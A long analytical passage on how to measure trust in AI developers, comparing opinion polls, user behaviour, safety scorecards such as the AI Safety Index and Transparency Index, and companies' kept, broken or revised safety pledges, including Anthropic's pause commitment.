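The poll answers may instead express a general mood. King's College London's briefing reports O'Neill's view that the low trust found in surveys may be a sign of a "culture of suspicion" more than a refusal to rely on people. If so, reported trust should fall when the mood worsens. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Yet the share who trusted AI's information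 at least most of the time hardly changed, from 22% in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) to 21% a year later. Use for research rose by 14 points over the same period. Reported trust did not change in line with either mood or use, which suggests that people were answering the question about accuracy on its merits. Mood could well have more effect on answers to a vaguer question about AI companies.

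People may also trust a product without trusting its maker, which would be reasonable because users have experience only of the product. Neither the Quinnipiac question nor YouGov's mentions a company, so their results cannot show whether this happens. A pollster could measure the difference by asking the same users how much they trust ChatGPT's answers and how much they trust OpenAI to report a failed safety test.

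### Whether use is the truer measure

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. By this argument, people's use of AI measures their trust in it better than any poll. A man who tells a pollster that he distrusts AI and then asks a chatbot about his rash has accepted a risk he could have avoided. His answer to the pollster had no consequences for him, and he may have meant it as a complaint about job losses or a call for regulation. If millions of people keep using a product while complaining about it, their complaints probably overstate their distrust.

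People who come back to a chatbot every day have probably found it useful, so their use is good evidence of the product's quality. A poll that showed complete distrust among them would be hard to believe. But their choice to use it reveals their attitude to a risk only if they know about the risk and can avoid it.

An experiment shows how much people depend on finding out when they are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would still follow it.

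| | Followed a chatbot that had been right | Followed a chatbot that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot's record made no reliable difference to whether people followed it. From behaviour alone, an observer would have concluded that people trusted an always-wrong chatbot about as much as an always-right one.

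The questions were difficult, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Chatbot users can often discover a mistake, for instance when a recipe fails, but they get almost no feedback on a developer's private conduct. If a company skips a safety test or keeps conversations it promised to delete, the chatbot's answers look the same. Continued use therefore doesn't show that users have considered such conduct and accepted it.

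Users may also know less about AI than people who avoid it. Futurism's *Mirror World* describes an experiment in which 234 students said whether they would use AI to help write four papers. Those who understood AI less were more willing to use it, even though they worried more about its ethics and its effect on humanity.

Other risks are impossible to avoid. If a developer releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, patients who have never used a chatbot are in as much danger as the developer's customers. Cancelling a subscription would not protect anyone, so a person who thinks the developer is reckless has little reason to give up a useful product. People can respond to such risks by supporting regulation instead, and 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

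### Behaviour that would reveal more

Some kinds of behaviour put more at stake than trying a chatbot does, although each can have causes other than trust.

| Behaviour | What it could show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing health or money problems | Trust that the company will protect the information | The user can't afford a professional, or doesn't know what the company stores |
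| Acting on answers without checking them | Trust that the answers are accurate | Little depends on the answer, or checking is difficult |
| Paying extra for a more private or safer service | Distrust of the ordinary service | The user is rich, or the better service has other attractions |
| Staying after a scandal | Continued trust in the company | The user never heard about it, or switching is difficult |

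Polls give some idea of what people share. A fifth of Americans have asked AI for medical advice and 15% have asked it for personal advice, and these people have probably typed in things they would not want published. The Melbourne study asked people whether they were comfortable sharing information with AI tools and relying on their output. Their answers are closer to behaviour than answers to a general question about trust, but they are still self-reported.

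To find out what privacy is worth to users, researchers could borrow a method from Glaeser and colleagues. Glaeser's team told each Harvard student that an assistant would drop an envelope in a public place, with the student's address on it and $10 inside. The student named a price for the envelope, and the researchers then drew a sum at random. If the sum was higher than the price, the student got that sum in cash. If it was lower, the assistant dropped the envelope, and the student got the $10 only if a stranger posted it. Students could only lose by lying, since one who valued the envelope at $6 but asked for $8 would miss an offer of $7.

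Researchers could ask chatbot users how much they would need to be paid to let a developer keep a year of their conversations. The price would depend on how embarrassing the conversations were as well as on trust. But if researchers asked a random half of the users about OpenAI and the rest about Google, the conversations would be equally embarrassing on average in both groups, so a difference in price would mostly reflect how people saw the two companies.

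Departures after a scandal are easy to misread unless researchers also ask which users heard about it. If 20% of users heard about a scandal, and half of them left but no one else did, the company would lose only 10% of its users, which could look as if nearly everyone still trusted it.

No single behaviour can represent all the others. The price Harvard students put on their envelopes correlated at only 0.16 with the amount they sent in the trust game, though both involved real money and trust in other people. A user who shares medical details with a chatbot may still refuse to let it manage her savings.

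### What the senders did not know

Having money at stake does not make trust accurate. In the Harvard game, senders whose partner came from a different country passed on only 22 cents less than other senders, but those partners gave back a share about 17 percentage points smaller. The 22-cent estimate is imprecise, so senders may have been somewhat more cautious than it suggests, but they do not seem to have expected such a large difference in what they got back.

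Glaeser and colleagues could detect this because they recorded both what the senders risked and what the recipients gave back. Data on how people use AI cover only the users, who correspond to the senders. Even a complete record of what users share, check, pay for and abandon would not show how the developer behaved in return.

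## Scorecards built from what companies disclose

Several organisations grade AI developers on safety and openness. This is a more direct way to assess the companies than surveying the public, but the grades are based mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

One of the broadest scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

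- Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities, such as helping hackers, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current Harms covers results on standard safety tests, privacy, military use and known incidents.
- Safety Frameworks covers published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Existential Safety covers plans for controlling future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
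- Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers openness about models, incidents and public policy.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and outside tests. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven reviewers, six of them academics, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

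| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
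| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

The three leaders all did best on Information Sharing and worst on Existential Safety. Reviewers thought none of them had an explicit strategy for controlling highly capable AI, and placed them above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

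### How rounding affects the grades

Anthropic's six letters convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding. The institute averages the domain scores before converting them to letters, and it seems to round the letters down. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and a domain score of 2.9 would also appear as a B-. If the institute always rounds down, the average of the letters should be lower than the published score for every company, and it is for all nine. The gap is largest for Z.ai, whose letters average 0.57, because an F can represent any score below 0.7.

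The companies' numerical scores are more informative than their letter grades, as with Edelman's cut-off between "distrust" and "neutral". News coverage emphasised that no company did better than a C+, but Anthropic would have received a B- if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the boundary, so its conduct may not have changed much. The institute's text still gives OpenAI a C+ in one place.

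### Two narrower scorecards

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, asked 100 questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Each adequate disclosure earned one point. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

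The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency had deteriorated. But they had also made the test harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the average now included companies they had not scored before. The companies scored in both years provide better evidence. Amazon lost 2 points and Meta lost 29, and a harder test alone would not easily explain that difference.

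SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

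These percentages partly reflect a demanding standard. In an earlier assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the best company met 82% of 42 recommended policies. The two lists cover different things, so the difference in scores doesn't show that companies have become worse. Comparing companies with their competitors is more useful. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best framework on every criterion, so companies could do much better by adopting practices their competitors already use.

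### How the scorecards rank the same companies

Five companies appear in all three scorecards.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Wan and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| Meta | 4th | 4th | 3rd |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

The AI Safety Index's ranking of the five companies differs from each of the other scorecards' rankings only in the order of two adjacent companies. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least that closely only one time in 24, so the scorecards probably measure something real about these companies.

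But that common factor may be how much the companies write down. All three scorecards rely heavily on the same public documents, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Which company leads also depends on which companies are compared. IBM, which is far ahead on transparency, does not appear in the other two scorecards.

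SaferAI rated Meta only one point above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments, whereas Google DeepMind's framework uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also counted evidence such as safety research.

### Conduct and paperwork

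Wan and colleagues measure disclosure, so a company can earn a point by revealing something discreditable. One indicator covers how much companies pay the people who produce their training data, where those people live and what protection they have. A company that admitted to paying them badly could score higher on this indicator than one that paid them well and said nothing.

SaferAI's ratings cover written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by setting a threshold for dangerous abilities, even if the threshold was too high to catch them in time. Companies may also ignore their commitments. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company with careful staff but a short policy, on the other hand, would get a lower score than it deserves.

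The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring conduct. Its reviewers consider tests that companies have run and harm that their products have reportedly caused. They gave xAI a failing grade on Current Harms after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors. They also assess a company's whistleblowing policy separately from its treatment of staff who speak up. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

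Even so, the institute cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess how well the companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Known incidents are an uneven measure too, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more lawsuits than an equally safe one with few users, and reviewers have no fixed rule to adjust for this. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out, the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

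### Agreement between scorers

Two members of Wan's team scored each company on each indicator separately, and they agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. The average score before companies replied was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree by chance 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The actual figure is about three quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which is good for judgements of this kind. This shows that the scorers applied the rules consistently, but not that the rules measure safety.

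Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can do this calculation for the AI Safety Index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An A and an F from two reviewers would produce the same published average as two Cs. The reviewers' comments suggest some disagreement. On the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

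At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more checked the results, and the team discussed disagreements until few remained. SaferAI does not report how often the researchers disagreed at first, but it publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader can check any score against the framework.

### Missing answers

The four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) also have the four lowest overall scores. If answering the survey had no effect on a company's score and careful companies were no more likely to answer it, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 126.

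Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions about safety. But not answering also lowers a company's grade directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators and reviewers have less evidence about companies that don't respond. Sixteen of the survey questions were about whistleblowing policies, which make up most of the Governance domain. The institute could measure how much not answering lowers grades by having some reviewers grade every company without seeing any survey answers.

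A lack of public disclosure is particularly hard to interpret when the company is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) warned that self-governance and voluntary disclosure are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies already had regulations to follow. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law. Reviewers still cannot credit a company for safety checks that it may have reported to a regulator but not published.

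Wan and colleagues normally give no point when a company does not disclose something, but they do give one if the company says it lacks the information and names the supplier who has it. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, the researchers searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, which they added to the reports before scoring them. If they had searched only by hand, they could have marked companies down for not disclosing information that those companies had published.

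A company can also be left off a scorecard because it declines to take part or doesn't publish the document being graded. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part in the Transparency Index and got no score. xAI submitted no report but still got a score of 14. SaferAI left out Mistral and Z.ai because they had promised safety frameworks but not published them, so Cohere came last among the companies SaferAI rated, with 8%.

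### Who chooses the weights

All 100 points in the Transparency Index count equally, while SaferAI's researchers chose the weights for their criteria. In the AI Safety Index, reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain, and the six domains count equally.

The order of the top three in the AI Safety Index hardly depends on the domain weights, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Lower ranks depend more on the weights. Judging by the letter grades, Z.ai would overtake Meta if Current Harms counted for half of the total. In SaferAI's rating, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if the weight on measures to reduce risk rose from 25% to 35%.

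The institute that publishes the AI Safety Index also campaigns for AI regulation, and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the index's previous edition, quoted the institute's president complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Another indicator covers a company's stance on safety laws.

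A company can be honest and competent and still oppose a ban, so endorsing the statement is a poor sign of trustworthiness. The effect on the scores is probably small. If all ten indicators in Information Sharing counted equally, this one could change an overall score by at most 0.07 (a tenth of 4.3, divided by six), while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. The institute's views may matter more in the choice of domains. It gives a sixth of the total to Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies fail, and someone more worried about privacy or jobs would have chosen different domains.

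### Raising a score without becoming safer

On its website, the Future of Life Institute tells each company how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would change how a company works, such as telling OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its safety advisers. Other advice is to publish documents such as a whistleblowing policy, which a company could do in a week without treating whistleblowers any better.

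Companies can also raise their scores by responding to the scorers. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft scores, and the average rose by nearly 10 points after companies replied. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The replies gave the public more information, which was the purpose of the exercise, but a company could gain these points without changing how it built or tested its models. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put into the process.

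SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third in SaferAI's rating with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and SaferAI's advice may well have improved the framework. But someone who knows the criteria can write a document that meets them, whether or not the company follows it.

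The largest companies show little sign of aiming for top transparency scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a scorecard may push companies to disclose about as much as their competitors but no more.

### The case for scoring disclosure

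The publishers defend their focus on disclosure by arguing that nobody can hold a company to account for what it keeps secret. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that policymakers need information about these models to regulate them, and that consumers need it to seek redress for harm. A written commitment also gives journalists and staff something specific to check. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own safety frameworks, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for such companies, but it gives them a slight financial reason to keep their commitments.

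Refusing to disclose is arguably also informative. A company with good test results can improve its reputation by publishing them, so outsiders may reasonably suspect that a company which publishes nothing has bad results or has run no tests.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a problem when disclosure would do an honest company little harm. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, so silence about it is weak evidence of anything worse. A whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets, and a company that treats its staff well has little reason to hide it. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs.

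The likelihood ratio helps to show which disclosures are the best evidence of trustworthiness. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index publish a change log, a record of updates to their models. The log is therefore equally common among the trustworthy and untrustworthy companies, whichever those are, and its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Customers may find the log useful, but it cannot help anyone tell which of these companies are trustworthy.

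Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests for risks. A company that had exaggerated its results would be reluctant to do that, because anyone could then expose it. Suppose that 20% of trustworthy companies and 2% of untrustworthy ones publish this material. If a company had a 50% chance of being trustworthy before we checked, that chance would rise to 91% if it had published and fall only to 45% if it had not, because most trustworthy companies do not publish either.

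| Disclosure | Companies that make it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being trustworthy with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change log | 13 of 13 | 1 | 50% | No company lacks one |
| Material for repeating risk tests | 1 of 13 | 10 (invented) | 91% | 45% |

In the Transparency Index, each of these disclosures is worth one point.

A rare disclosure is not always a strong sign, though. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed restrictive terms in it, according to the institute's July 2025 edition. IBM's openness may also have little to do with honesty. It sells mainly to other businesses, which may expect more documentation, and it said one of its models cost only $10 million to build. A company that has spent far more has more to lose by helping competitors. If openness depends mostly on the business a company is in, the true ratio is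 well below 10.

### Whether scores predict later conduct

None of the three publishers appears to have tested whether companies with high scores go on to behave better. The few available comparisons are not encouraging. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth, ahead of Meta, and in its next edition it credited xAI with a formal safety framework with quantitative thresholds. By July 2026, xAI had fallen to seventh, and reviewers considered those thresholds effectively non-binding because they weren't tied to decisions about releasing models. The institute had also added an indicator for safety incidents, which may explain part of the fall. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66 over the same year, although reviewers criticised it for weakening a pledge to pause development.

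To test properly whether scores predict conduct, researchers would fix the scores on one date and list in advance what to check afterwards, such as whether a company published its promised test results with its next model and finished outside testing before release. People who had not seen the scores would then record what each company did. With only nine companies, the correlation between scores and conduct would have to reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers could learn more by following every new model for several years and testing the indicators one at a time. They might find, for example, that companies that name their outside testers are more likely to finish testing before release, but that companies with longer safety frameworks are not.

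## Companies' promises checked against their conduct

Investigators can compare a company's promises with what it later did. A long record of such comparisons is direct evidence of reliability, one of the qualities O'Neill said to look for. Scorecards that count published policies don't measure whether companies follow them.

A kept promise is stronger evidence that a company is trustworthy when breaking it was more tempting. One of the promises that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 was to report what their models can do, and all sixteen have done so. But any company with a model to sell would publish that anyway, so an untrustworthy company is about as likely to keep this promise as a trustworthy one. Holding back a finished model for months to keep a promise is much stronger evidence.

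### Promises that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) explains why published ethics principles are not enough. The principles do not bind a company, it is often unclear what actions should follow from them, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the company has acted on them. Airline passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

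Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood other people can assess from evidence and arguments. "We take safety seriously" fails this test, because no conduct would clearly contradict it. "We will publish our safety tests on the day we release a model" passes, and anyone can check it. "We will protect our models from thieves" is falsifiable too, but most of the evidence is inside the company.

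A promise can be easy to check and still be weak evidence of a company's intentions. Rosenstock considers a signal's fakeability, meaning how easily it could be sent without doing what it stands for. Publishing a principle takes a few hours of writing. Costly signals are harder to fake, but Rosenstock points out that they may be incompatible with competitive success, so a company that sends them could lose its market to one that does not.

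A binding constraint lets people rely on a company without having to trust it, because it makes breaking a promise illegal or expensive. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure. Under the agreement, its nonprofit foundation had a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, the foundation did so in September 2026, about six weeks early. The promise was specific, public and dated, so it clearly counts as kept. But an unreliable company would probably have kept it too, since the state could enforce it.

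Laws that hold developers to their safety promises work only if the penalty is large enough. If California had a one-in-five chance of catching a developer that violated its own safety framework, the maximum fine of $1 million would mean an expected cost of $200,000. A large company could lose far more by delaying a major release.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the sixteen companies' conduct against their eight commitments, on subjects such as testing, security and research into risks to society. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it was doing what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's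 score depended on what it chose to publish.

The companies had promised, for example, to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for this promise, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 60%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it signed only in July 2024, at least ten months after the others.

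Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but it could not have been higher than 21%, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three points available. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government.

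A company can miss a point without having broken its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and a company with good security may have sensible reasons not to describe it. The 17% therefore measures how often companies demonstrated that they had kept the promise rather than how often they kept it.

Other points were too easy to earn. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

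Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions before discussing the rest. They would have agreed on about half by chance, given the scores they gave, so their agreement was only halfway between chance and perfect. The Transparency Index's scorers got about three quarters of the way. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. Their scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because the companies might have done the same without making them.

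### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more demanding promises. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The number of signatories later grew to twenty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

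The kept rate is 38% by the first count (6 of 16) and 60% by the second (12 of 20). The second count was more generous because a company needed only to have published some framework, even months late. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks that he could retrieve, including a draft that xAI dated 10 February 2025. xAI published a slightly different version ten days later and the next one in August. Whether xAI kept its promise therefore depends on whether the coder accepts a draft.

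Judging whether companies follow their frameworks is even harder. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, so a company that has promised to consider a pause can comply without pausing.

### Weaker pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The versions Zhu compared show that the companies made quite different changes.

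| Company and versions | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only while it has a significant lead |
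| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's set of protections against the theft of its models and their misuse to make weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research does not include the figure "2x", so outsiders will find it harder to argue that a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind also began allowing itself to consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

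Meta's change may matter less than the headings suggest. Its earlier framework already required staff to reduce a high risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids release without strong evidence that they have done so. Meta's change also concerns releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's pledge in version 2.2 concerned training one. "Weakened pledges to pause" is therefore a loose description of what the four companies did.

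Anthropic (2026) published its reasons when it released version 3.0 in February. Its tests could not establish whether some models had crossed a threshold. Those models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company alone might not be able to achieve some of the security Anthropic had planned for future models.

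Competition was another reason. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Rosenstock described this problem, and it is real. But a company could use the same argument to abandon almost any promise that became hard to keep, and promises are most informative when they are hard to keep.

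### Reversed bans on military use

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military uses of their AI, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defence work. A ban in a company's rules for customers states its current policy, so the company can change it without breaking its word unless it had promised to keep the ban. It would break its word if it sold to an army while telling the public that it did not. Still, staff or customers who chose a company because of its ban have reason to rely less on its other policies.

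Anthropic still has limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but these are difficult to check. News reports linked its AI to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Krishan (2026) recounts in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. A company cannot show that a customer stayed within its limits if it cannot see how the customer uses its product.

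### Coding one pledge

Anthropic's pledge in version 2.2 to pause training looks specific enough to check. A coder would need to answer these questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did Anthropic promise? | To pause training a model if it became as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security was in place |
| By when? | No date; the duty begins when a model becomes that capable |
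| What would break the promise? | Training the model further without the security |
| What evidence would reveal a breach? | Dated test results and training records, which are inside the company |
| What happened? | Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| Result | Openly revised, with no publicly known breach |

It would be too generous to say that Anthropic kept the pledge, because there is no public sign that it ever forced the company to stop training. A conditional promise can go untested for years, and Anthropic decides whether a model has met the condition. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of Anthropic's own arguments for the change was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

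Another coder could reasonably reach a different result. Anthropic admitted that it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its pledge might count as too vague to judge. A coder who started from the 2023 wording might call the pledge silently revised, because Zhu found no mention of the first change in Anthropic's account of version 2.0. That would be rather harsh, since version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances.

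Coders should fix the starting version of a company's promise and define a breach before they look at what the company did. Otherwise, Anthropic's supporters and critics can each choose the version that supports their view.

### What goes into the kept rate

Suppose a company called Elm made 20 pledges. It kept 9, broke 3 and openly revised 4, and the other 4 are too vague to judge.

| Pledges in the count | Kept | Total | Kept rate |
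|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| All except the vague ones | 9 | 16 | 56% |
| Only those kept or broken | 9 | 12 | 75% |

Elm could say it keeps three quarters of its promises, and a critic could say it keeps fewer than half, without either of them lying.

Leaving revised pledges out of the kept rate also creates a loophole. If Elm had announced that it was revising the three broken pledges the day before it broke them, its kept rate would have been 100% (9 out of 9) with the same conduct. Replacing the three with vague language would have had the same effect. But counting every revision as a failure would punish a company for correcting a promise that turned out to be useless or dangerous. The best solution is to publish all four numbers and list the revised pledges, so that readers can judge each one.

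Zhu traced 69 commitments from Anthropic's version 2.2 to version 3.0. Only 9 were essentially the same in the new version, and 4 were stronger. The other 56 had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, so anyone who checks Anthropic's conduct against version 3.0 alone will miss most of what it used to promise.

### Whether an open revision counts against a company

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

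The warning was in a footnote and originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that many people still took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Even so, they prefer an open revision to a pledge the company would not have followed. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

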